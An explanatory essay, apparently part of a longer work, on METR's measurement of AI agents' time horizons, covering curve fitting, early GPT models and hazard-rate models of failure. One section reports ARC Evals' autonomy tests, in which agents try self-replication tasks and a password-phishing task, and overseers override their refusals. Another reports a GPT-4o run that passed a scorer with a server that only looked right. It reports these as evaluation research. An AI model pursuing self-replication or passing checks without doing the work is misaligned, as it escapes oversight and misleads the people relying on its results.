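METR's code made this worse until March 2026. It used regularization, which penalizes large parameter values to keep a fit from overreacting to sparse data. The penalty was on $\beta^2$, so it made every curve a little too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the model's 50% time horizon came out too long. Weak models' 50% time horizons tended to come out too short, and 80% time horizons were generally too short.

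METR corrected the mistake on 3 March. The correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with Claude Opus 4.6 falling from about 14.5 hours to 12. Some older models' 80% time horizons changed by more. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days.

Barry also replaced the logistic curve with about ten alternatives. Some allowed for a small chance of failure even on the easiest task, one used a formula from the study of survival times, and another was a rolling average. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% time horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

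Barry compared the curves by hiding one task family at a time and checking how well each curve predicted the hidden results. A logistic curve with the same steepness for all models predicted them best. This suggests that METR mostly adds noise by fitting a separate steepness for each model. It also means that a model's 80% time horizon may add very little information to its 50% horizon, since with a common steepness the first is the same fraction of the second for every model.

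The choice of curve matters less after correcting for errors in the human times. Barry estimated the effect of these errors by adding random error to the human times, seeing how much the time horizons grew, and extrapolating backwards to zero error. For Claude Opus 4.6, this gave time horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes with four different curves. Also leaving out the public tasks lowered the estimate to a little over 5 hours.

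These figures are rough, but they show how much reasonable choices can change a published estimate of 12 hours. At TH1.1's doubling time, going from 5 hours to 12 takes about five and a half months. Errors in the human times had little effect on the 50% time horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so correcting for them would also make growth in early 2026 look slower.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, offers an explanation for the 9-hour result that would also affect the growth rate. METR's tasks come mainly from two tests, with the software atomic actions making up roughly the easiest quarter and HCAST most of the rest. Lewis suspects that a small gain in ability raises success more sharply on HCAST tasks than on the atomic actions, because each HCAST task has many steps that must all go right. A single curve fitted to both therefore has a slope between the shallow one that fits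 the atomic actions and the steep one that fits HCAST. When Barry turned all the failures on short tasks into passes, the curve could match HCAST's steeper slope.

If Lewis is right, steady progress would appear to speed up once models had mastered the atomic actions and moved on to HCAST. METR's data show a faster trend from about that point, in 2024. The test itself may therefore have produced part of the speed-up, though Lewis presents this only as a possibility. It couldn't explain any later acceleration among models that had already mastered the short tasks.

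### Estimating difficulty from the results

METR's method is a variation on item response theory, which testers use to score exams. It estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from nothing but right and wrong answers. A question that only the best students get right must be hard, and a student who gets hard questions right must be good. The simplest version, the Rasch model, is

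$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{ability} - \text{difficulty}$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. It is zero when the probability is 50% and rises by the same amount every time the odds double. METR's curve has the same form, but METR measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time humans take instead of estimating it from the models' results. This lets METR express ability in hours, but it assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount.

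Nguyen and Fithian dropped that requirement. They estimated each task's difficulty mainly from how the models did on it, and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Their model also accounts for tasks in the same family being similarly hard and for repeated runs tending to agree. To get a model's time horizon, they found the difficulty at which it has a 50% chance of success and used the curve to convert that difficulty to human time.

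Success rates barely change with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, so time horizons in that range are very unstable. A model with a 15-minute time horizon has only a slightly better chance at tasks of any length than one with a 4-minute time horizon. GPT-4's time horizon is in this range, which may partly explain why it fell by more than half when METR changed the tasks.

To test their model, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Their predictions beat those of Barry's common-steepness curve on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from six AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The new time horizons for some of these are outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. But the two methods give nearly the same curves for the strongest AI models.

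Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in time horizons. They object mainly to what a given number of minutes means. When they rescaled their ability scores to match METR's chart, the two were almost identical, with a correlation of over 0.99. Ability depends on a model's results on every task, so one flat stretch makes little difference to it. They conclude that METR may have been measuring ability in this sense all along, and that its numbers are less accurate as lengths of time. They also see no reason to expect the pattern to continue for tasks longer than 30 hours. Difficulty could level off again or rise more steeply there, and METR's straight line wouldn't show which.

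### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

On a good scale, equal steps represent equal changes. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as a rise from 20°C to 30°C. Lewis argues that nobody has a scale like this for AI capability, and that questions such as whether AI is improving exponentially therefore have no clear answer.

On METR's tasks, a model's time horizon roughly doubles with every 6-percentage-point increase in the share of tasks it passes. The same results form a fairly straight line when plotted as scores and an exponential curve when plotted as hours.

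Taking hours literally as a measure of capability also leads to absurd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes on TH1.1, and Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 719 minutes. By that measure, a minor update improved AI more than all the research that led up to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that this comparison is perhaps unfair, given the error bars, but similar examples are easy to find. By the same measure, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

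Lewis thinks the exponential trend may come partly from how the people METR timed slow down on harder tasks. The time someone needs tends to multiply as a task gets harder for them, and a less able person takes several times as long over the same task. A mathematics PhD student might answer a question in an hour that would take someone else weeks with a textbook, but few people would call the student hundreds of times better at maths. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, steady gains in AI ability will produce exponential growth in time horizons.

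Item response theory doesn't solve this. Each step up the Rasch scale multiplies the odds of success by the same amount, much as in chess's Elo ratings. This works for chess because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning games. But equal steps in the odds of passing METR's tasks needn't be equal steps in skill, because passing them isn't the same as being good at software work.

Lewis is right about capability, but METR's literal claim doesn't depend on a capability scale. A model that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours can do tasks twice as long as a model with a 6-hour time horizon can, but it isn't necessarily twice as capable or useful. Kwa makes the same point about usefulness in the January note for METR. A model with twice the time horizon might need human help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take a person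 longer to sort out.

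## From seconds to minutes between GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has a 50% time horizon of about 9 seconds, while GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of about 5 minutes. *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's TH1 data, gives both figures to one decimal place. The table below adds the success rates that Kwa and colleagues published for the software atomic actions, which take people up to 30 seconds, and for the HCAST tasks, which take a minute or more.

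| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Success on atomic actions | Success on HCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.4 seconds | 40% | 0% (assumed) |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36.3 seconds | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 98% | 23% |

GPT-4 came out 1,020 days after GPT-3. A doubling time of seven months, or about 213 days, would give 28 times the time horizon over that period. The actual growth was slightly faster:

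$$\frac{324 \text{ seconds}}{8.9 \text{ seconds}} \approx 36 \approx 2^{5.2}, \qquad 2^{1020/213} \approx 28$$

That is 5.2 doublings, or one every 197 days. This is close to METR's seven-month doubling time, which shows only that these models lie near METR's trend line. It doesn't confirm a prediction, since METR used the same models to calculate the seven-month figure.

On TH1.1, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. This is 24 times GPT-3's horizon, which implies a doubling time of 224 days. METR's 95% confidence intervals for this GPT-4 model are 2.5 to 10.3 minutes on TH1 and 1.6 to 6.9 minutes on TH1.1, so either estimate is compatible with a seven-month doubling time.

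### What GPT-3 could do

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented GPT-3 as an enlarged GPT-2, with almost the same design but 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. Its main finding was that a model of this size can pick up a task from examples in its input, without further training. To translate a sentence, a user would type several English sentences with their French translations, then the new English sentence, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern with the French translation.

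This worked best when the answer was short. GPT-3 answered 71% of the questions in a trivia test correctly. It also got 65% on a set of analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, where the average applicant got 57%. In arithmetic, its accuracy depended heavily on the length of the sum:

| Addition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Two digits | 100% |
| Three digits | 80% |
| Four digits | about 25% |
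| Five digits | about 10% |

GPT-3 had to give each answer without writing out any working. Brown and colleagues found almost none of the three-digit sums in the training data, and many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one. This suggests that GPT-3 was attempting the calculation rather than recalling answers, but couldn't do many steps reliably.

GPT-3 did much better at writing prose. It wrote articles of about 200 words from the headlines and subtitles of real news stories. Around 80 people tried to tell these from the originals and were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The result was the same for articles of about 500 words.

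A person would need far longer than nine seconds to write a 500-word news article, so GPT-3's time horizon is not a limit on how much it could write. But the articles only had to look real. GPT-3 had only the headline and subtitle to work from, so it made up the rest. An invented detail can go unnoticed in a news story, but a call to an invented function will usually crash a program. Most of METR's tasks are like the programming example, with an answer that a program can check.

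Brown and colleagues saw that unreliable output would limit what GPT-3 could do without supervision. They considered a propaganda bot whose posts made sense 99% of the time and concluded that a person would still have to filter them. They also suspected that training a model to predict text would eventually stop being enough, and that useful systems, such as virtual assistants, might be better thought of as acting towards a goal than as predicting text. They suggested learning from human judgements and reinforcement learning as ways forward.

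GPT-3's context window, the amount of text it could take into account at once, was also too small for it to work as an agent. It held 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 words. In an agent loop, the window has to hold the instructions, every command so far and all the resulting output, and one long error message could fill much of that space.

GPT-3 also couldn't use tools properly. METR's scaffold requires a model to put the name of a tool in angle brackets before its command. In one run that Kwa and colleagues describe, GPT-3 used a different format even after the scaffold sent it a reminder. GPT-3 may have had a reasonable idea of what to do next, but the scaffold couldn't carry out its commands.

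### What GPT-3.5 added

GPT-3.5 is a family of models that OpenAI developed from GPT-3. METR dates it to March 2022, when OpenAI released code-davinci-002, a model for writing code, and text-davinci-002, a version of that model trained further to follow instructions.

GPT-3 needed examples because it was trained only to continue text, and the same opening can have many plausible continuations. When Brown and colleagues gave it the first sentence of a news article, it often continued as if the sentence were a tweet and wrote replies. They had to put three complete articles in the input before it reliably wrote a fourth. After instruction training, a user could just ask for an article. This matters for unaided work because a scaffold gives a model a goal and a list of tools, but not dozens of worked examples.

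Training on code also helps agents, because they act mainly by writing commands and scripts. GPT-3.5 solved 48% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions.

Success on the atomic actions rose from 65% for GPT-3 to 95% for GPT-3.5. METR's figures don't show how much of this improvement came from code training, instruction training or anything else OpenAI changed. The improvement hardly extended to longer work. GPT-3.5 could nearly always choose the right file or complete a line of code, but it passed only 1% of the HCAST tasks, which required combining such steps.

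### What OpenAI reported about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) consists mostly of exam and test results. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86%, up from GPT-3.5's 70%. It also got 67% on HumanEval, a coding test.

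Its results on LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles, were more modest:

| Puzzles | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| Medium | 8 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| Hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

In Codeforces programming contests, GPT-4's rating was below that of 95% of human competitors. Although it could outscore most people taking the bar exam, it was still weak at difficult programming problems, even when they were short and fully specified.

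Citing competition and safety, OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, training compute or training method, or how it constructed the training data, so there are no official figures for comparing its scale with GPT-3's. The context windows are easier to compare. One version of GPT-4 accepted about 32,000 tokens, roughly 16 times as many as GPT-3 and enough for a few dozen commands and their results.

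OpenAI did disclose that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance in advance. It trained a series of smaller models, the largest with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, and fitted a curve to their results:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

$L$ is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and $C$ is the training compute. The constant $c$ is the loss that would remain however much compute OpenAI used. The curve predicted GPT-4's loss accurately, and a similar one predicted its success on most groups of HumanEval problems. OpenAI published no such forecast of how GPT-4 would do as an agent.

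The report also lists weaknesses that matter more in long tasks than in exams. GPT-4 made up facts, didn't learn from experience and could be confidently wrong without checking its work. A confident mistake in an exam affects the marks for only one question, but an agent that makes one halfway through a task will usually build the rest of its work on it.

### The first agents

On 30 March 2023, just over two weeks after GPT-4 came out, the developer Toran Richards released Auto-GPT, which he described as "An Autonomous GPT-4 Experiment". This free scaffold let anyone with access to OpenAI's models set a goal and see how far a model such as GPT-4 would get without human help. A similar program, BabyAGI, followed three days later.

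ARC Evals, the research group that became METR at the end of 2023, was running a more careful version of the same experiment. It wanted to know whether a model could survive on its own by earning money, renting computers, installing copies of itself and getting around obstacles. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of four agents on twelve tasks that the researchers considered easier than surviving in this way.

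Three of the agents used GPT-4 and one used Anthropic's Claude. The simplest agent could only run commands and write down its reasoning. The other three could also browse the web in text form and hand parts of a task to new copies of the model. Each agent tried each task once, for a total of 48 runs.

A person watched the runs but gave no help with the tasks, stepping in mainly to stop the agent from doing harm and to override refusals. For example, if the model wrote that it couldn't complete a task, the overseer changed this to a statement that it would make a plan, and the run continued. The results therefore show which tasks the agents could do, whether or not they would have refused them without this intervention.

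The agents succeeded in 9 of the 48 runs. All four found a password on a computer, and two found the number of valid votes in Austria's 2022 presidential election on Wikipedia. Two made a phone call through an online service, and one listed the ten most-read articles on the BBC's website, although the researchers had used that task while developing the browsing tool. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in a picture and installing a language model on a rented server.

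ARC Evals didn't time people on these tasks, so the results don't give a time horizon. But looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia is a one-minute task in METR's later collection, and two of the four agents failed at it. One of them didn't scroll far enough down the page and decided to wait for the election results to come out.

### Where the agents stalled

The agents could usually write a sensible plan and carry out many of its steps, but they tended to fail when something went wrong. One agent couldn't work out why its command for making a Bitcoin wallet failed and got stuck in a loop. In the dog-counting task, another decided to train its own image recogniser, then made up the training data and the passwords it needed. For one of the four agents, more than half the failures ended in a loop.

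The longest run that Kinniment and colleagues describe had more than a hundred actions. The goal was to obtain a particular Harvard student's password with a fake email. The student had agreed to take part, and the overseers would have intercepted any email. The agent began by handing the research to a copy of itself, but it left out that the target was at Harvard, so the copy researched the wrong person. The agent never noticed this mistake and wrote an email based on the findings. It then built an unconvincing imitation of the university's login page, tried to sign up for web hosting, and got stuck clicking the wrong part of the page.

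In another task, the Claude agent had to make sure its own scaffold would restart after a crash. It guessed where the scaffold was stored instead of looking, wrote a restart script based on the wrong guess, and tested the script by trying to shut the scaffold down. The researchers had given it only a dummy copy, but if the real scaffold had been running there, the agent would have ended its own run.

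Some of these failures were due to the set-up rather than the model. GPT-4 completed four tasks with the more elaborate scaffold but only two with the simple one. The researchers also had the models always choose the most probable next token, which makes results easier to reproduce. They thought a little randomness might have broken some of the loops.

A pre-release GPT-4 with much the same elaborate scaffold completed only one task. Kinniment and colleagues suggest that the extra training OpenAI gave GPT-4 before release, to make it more helpful and less harmful, may have improved it as an agent. By contrast, OpenAI found that the same training made no difference on average to its multiple-choice exam scores. The evidence is thin, because the researchers ran each task only once and the pre-release model had a much smaller context window, of about 6,000 words.

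The researchers concluded that their agents were far from able to survive on their own. They were less confident that this would hold for the next generation of models, and expected that better scaffolds and further training could make agents much more competent.

Progress over the following year was slow. OpenAI tested GPT-4o, released in May 2024, on similar tasks, and the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports no successes in 100 trials. In most of them, GPT-4o completed individual steps, such as logging in to a remote computer. A few trials passed the automatic scorer, but human reviewers found that the agent hadn't done the job. In one, it had set up a server that looked right from the outside but had no language model producing the answers.

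METR's measurements show much the same pattern. On the TH1.1 tasks, METR measured a time horizon of 5 or 6 minutes for GPT-4o, depending on the software used to run the tests. The original GPT-4, released 14 months earlier, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. The time horizon therefore less than doubled over a period in which a seven-month doubling time would have quadrupled it.

### How reliable the early time horizons are

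By the time METR began measuring time horizons, OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR instead tested two later models, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and plotted them at the originals' release dates. OpenAI advertises them as equivalent to the originals, but Kwa and colleagues could not check this. If the original GPT-3 had half the time horizon of its substitute, the doubling time between GPT-3 and GPT-4 would be 165 days instead of 197. If it had twice the time horizon, the doubling time would be 243 days. Within this range of error, GPT-3's time horizon would still be between 4 and 18 seconds.

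GPT-4's figures don't have this problem. METR tested the original March 2023 version and ran it on the TH1.1 tasks before OpenAI withdrew that model too.

The time horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 depend almost entirely on the 66 atomic actions. GPT-3 passed none of the longer tasks, and GPT-2's context window was too small for METR's scaffold, so METR assumed that it would have failed them all. Three of the five kinds of atomic action are multiple choice, and random guessing would get a quarter of those questions right. If all the atomic actions were multiple choice, correcting for guessing would lower GPT-2's score from 40% to 20% and GPT-3's from 65% to 53%. The true correction is smaller, since some of the questions aren't multiple choice. METR doesn't correct for guessing, but says that doing so would affect only these two models and wouldn't meaningfully change the results.

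The difference in how METR timed people could matter more, since only the HCAST times include reading the instructions and working out how to submit. If timing the atomic actions the same way had added ten seconds to each, GPT-3's time horizon would be about 19 seconds, and the growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would be 17-fold instead of 36-fold.

GPT-3.5's time horizon, 36 seconds, is the least certain of the four. METR had no tasks between the longest atomic action, at 30 seconds, and the shortest HCAST task, at a minute. GPT-3.5 passed nearly all the shorter tasks and almost none of the longer ones, so its time horizon could probably be twice as long without changing the results much. The apparent acceleration after GPT-3.5, from a doubling every 323 days to one every 115, is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up.

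TH1.1 doesn't help with any of this, because METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on it. Running those models would have required large changes to the scaffold. When METR combined their old time horizons with the new ones for later models, the doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days. A similar result was likely, because both trends start with the same three points.

The order in which METR did the work provides a better test. METR first tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on only the longer tasks, from HCAST and RE-Bench. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every six months, but only two of the models were from 2023, both versions of GPT-4. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. METR then wrote the atomic actions and tested the older models to see whether the trend extended further back.

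After METR added two models from 2025, the doubling time on the longer tasks was 172 days from 2023 onwards, compared with 207 days for all tasks and models since 2019. Kwa and colleagues say the difference is within the margin of error. The 207-day figure also includes the later models, which brings the two numbers closer together, but GPT-2 and GPT-4 alone give about 210 days for the early period, so the agreement doesn't depend on that overlap.

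The 172-day trend can also be extended backwards from GPT-4's 5.4 minutes and compared with what METR measured:

| Model | Extended backwards | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75 seconds | 36 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 5 seconds | 9 seconds |
| GPT-2 | 0.8 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

This calculation is rough because METR's fitted line doesn't pass exactly through GPT-4, but all three estimates are within about a factor of three of each other, over a period in which time horizons grew 135-fold. The longer tasks, on which the older models scored nothing or almost nothing, would have been enough to predict that GPT-3 could manage only a few seconds of work, but not to determine whether the doubling time before 2023 was closer to six months or eight.

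## Why fewer errors per step allow longer work

A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose that a task has $n$ steps and that an agent gets each one right with probability $p$, whatever happened on the others. If a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing it is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $q$ and taking logarithms gives the number of steps the agent can manage at that rate:

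$$n = \frac{\ln q}{\ln p}$$

An agent with a 99% success rate per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row, and raising the rate to 99.9% increases that to about 693 steps. If each step takes a person one minute, this improvement lengthens the 50% time horizon from a little over an hour to about eleven and a half hours.

| Success per step | Steps at 50% | Steps at 80% | Score on ten-step tasks |
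|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 35% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 99% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99.9% |

When errors are rare, the number of steps $n$ that an agent has a 50% chance of completing without error is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. Halving the error rate therefore doubles $n$, however rare errors already are. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy per step makes $n$ ten times as large, but raises the score on a test of ten-step tasks by less than one percentage point.

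In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues used the formula to argue that time horizons can grow exponentially even as progress on short tests slows. A model that starts at 50% accuracy per step doubles the length of task it can complete when it reaches 71%, and doubles it again at 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. The gain needed for each doubling shrinks from 21 points to one.

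In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun had already used the same formula to argue against language models, saying that their errors would compound until long outputs were nearly always wrong. With a 1% error rate per token, only 37% of 100-token outputs would be correct. The two arguments differ only in whether they assume the error rate stays constant or keeps falling.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical software engineers using the same improving agent. One checks the agent's code every few hours and cares how often it is right. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, each new model matters less to this engineer. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, and since task length has no maximum, this engineer can keep benefiting as the agent improves.

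### Adding numbers for as long as possible

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that is hard only because it is long. They gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the list.

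Seven open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters each did the task a hundred times, without being allowed to write out any working. All except the two smallest got the first total right nearly every time. But the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task required no knowledge that only a larger model would have.

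The models also became less accurate from turn to turn, which the formula doesn't allow for. One possible cause was that their input was getting longer. Another was that earlier mistakes may have made later ones more likely, because a model trained to continue text will tend to follow a series of wrong answers with another wrong answer. To tell these causes apart, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. They then checked whether the model correctly added the number at turn 100 to the previous total, whether or not that total was right.

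Models with over 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were right. The more wrong answers the researchers put in, the worse the models did, including the largest ones. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. Reinforcement learning may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern. They may also have worked out each turn afresh, because their reasoning from earlier turns was not kept in the context. Telling models to recheck their previous total helped much less, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking. Deleting older turns helped, but this is possible only because the latest total contains everything the model needs.

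Reasoning also let models do many more steps in one turn. Without written working, even very large models couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers at once. With reasoning, and a required success rate of 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the formula, these lengths correspond to per-step accuracies of 99.81%, 99.95% and 99.99%, which are too close together for any ordinary short test to distinguish.

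All these models are from 2025, and the task is artificial, since a real agent would write a one-line program to add up the numbers. Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in other researchers' notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks, and thought that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled it. In one, the agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. They were judging from short descriptions, though, and an agent can repeat itself for other reasons. The arithmetic task provides evidence that errors can make further errors more likely, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in real work.

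### A half-life for AI agents

METR's data don't record individual steps, but they do include each task's human time. In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, suggested treating every minute of human time as a step. He borrowed the idea of a hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. An agent's hazard rate is its chance of failing in the next minute's worth of the task, given that it hasn't failed yet. If this rate is constant, success declines with length in the way that a radioactive material decays, and the 50% time horizon $h$ is the agent's half-life:

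$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-day time horizon has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task, so it has only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

The formula also suggests how small the differences between models might be. GPT-4, with a time horizon of about 5 minutes, would complete a minute's worth of work 88% of the time. The figure would be 99.4% for o3 and 99.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon is more than six times as long as o3's.

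With a constant hazard rate, the 80% time horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third, of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If time horizons double every seven months, agents would go from 50% to 80% success on a given task in about a year, and from 50% to 99% in about four years.

METR's results only roughly match the prediction that a model's 80% time horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should be 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. But for the models up to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the predicted 80% horizon is nearly four hours, but METR's figures imply 70 minutes, or a little over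 two hours if its mistakes on very short tasks are excluded. These results aren't independent, because the models all took much the same test, but the 80% horizons are all shorter than predicted.

The formula fits people even less well. METR's human baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would fall to 0.4% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. (Ord puts the prediction at 6%, apparently because he halved the success rate each time the length doubled instead of squaring it.) Ord suggested that people might be better at fixing their earlier mistakes, or that the data might mix strong and weak baseliners.

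### Hazard rates that seem to fall

Nine months later Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This is the standard next step up from a constant hazard rate:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

When $k$ is 1, this is Ord's half-life formula. When $k$ is above 1, the hazard rate rises as the task goes on, as it does for an ageing machine. When $k$ is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. This consistency persuaded Ord more than the quality of the fit, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as one without it. Most values were around 0.6, so the hazard rate drops by about a quarter each time the agent gets twice as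 far into the task.

The table compares three curves for an agent with a four-hour time horizon. METR uses the logistic curve, which here has the steepness of 0.8 from the earlier example.

| Human time | Constant hazard | Weibull, $k$ = 0.6 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.7% | 97% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 96% | 88% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 74% | 75% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 25% |
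| 40 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 14% |

With $k$ between 0.63 and 0.82, the Weibull curve puts 80% horizons at a sixth to a quarter of the 50% horizons, which matches METR's measurements. It also predicts higher success rates than a constant error rate would on tasks well beyond an agent's time horizon, and lower ones on short tasks.

For people, $k$ was about 0.37. If a person and an agent had the same 50% time horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Newer models had much lower hazard rates than older ones, but $k$ had hardly changed. Ord therefore still sees an important difference between how people's and agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. He had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a more human $k$, because its 50% horizon was much more impressive than its 80% horizon, and was puzzled when it didn't.

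The choice of curve matters most for very reliable work. For the agent in the table, the 99% time horizon is three and a half minutes with a constant hazard rate, 46 seconds with the logistic curve and 12 seconds with the Weibull curve. The gap between the logistic and Weibull figures is larger in Hamilton's fits, where, according to Ord, the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. The logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. These are weak reasons to trust either curve's 99% figure.

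### Why the curves can't settle the question

Each of METR's tasks has only one length, so these curves compare short tasks with different, longer tasks rather than following an agent through a single task. The hazard rate can therefore appear to fall even if it doesn't fall within any task.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest, with a constant hazard rate in each group. It will pass 73% of one-hour tasks. Given that result, if every task had the same hazard rate, it would pass only 0.6% of 16-hour tasks. Instead it will pass 25% of them, nearly all from the easier half. A single curve fitted to these results would show a steeply falling hazard rate.

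Ord had mentioned this problem in his first essay, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that it is unavoidable. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates will reproduce METR's logistic curve exactly, and so will some mixture of tasks with rising hazard rates. A Weibull curve with $k$ below 1 can't distinguish between these cases either, and more tasks of the same kind wouldn't help. The 80% horizons are therefore evidence against a single hazard rate for all tasks, but not against a constant hazard rate within each task, so Ord may have given up his original idea too soon.

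Repeated runs are more informative, because a task that is unusually hard for an agent will be hard every time. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the hazard rate falls within tasks, and signs that it rises for several of the strongest models. But these signs disappeared for the strongest models on TH1.1 when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. They also depend on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

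Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic. Each step multiplies the previous result by a number from one list and adds a number from another. Each 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem, so the first 24 calculations were the same in both. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when there were 24 more steps to do. Three further comparisons on new problems showed drops of 10 to 14 percentage points. Another open model, gpt-oss-20b, had a success rate 32 points lower on the first 48 steps when the problem had 96.

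A longer problem has longer lists as well as more steps, so lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model gets careless when it has more to do. Zhao separated the two effects by giving the models the long lists and asking for only the first half of the steps. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists lowered accuracy by about 12 points, although they added only 144 tokens to the input. Asking for more steps made a difference of about one point, which could easily be chance. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the drop in accuracy, and asking for more steps accounted for about a third.

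When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct intermediate result, the model's error rate on those steps returned to roughly its rate on short problems. This is a reason for people who use agents to split long work at points where somebody can check the result.

Both models are small and did sums without tools, so these numbers may not apply to METR's tasks. But a model's $p$ clearly varies. Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning protected models from their own earlier mistakes, but Zhao's models lost accuracy on longer problems even with reasoning. An improvement on short tasks may therefore increase the length of tasks an agent can complete by less than the formula predicts.

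### Noticing and repairing errors

The formula counts a task as failed after any mistake, but agents can often see the results of their actions and correct their mistakes. For example, a programmer who introduces a bug can notice a failed test, fix the bug and still complete the task.

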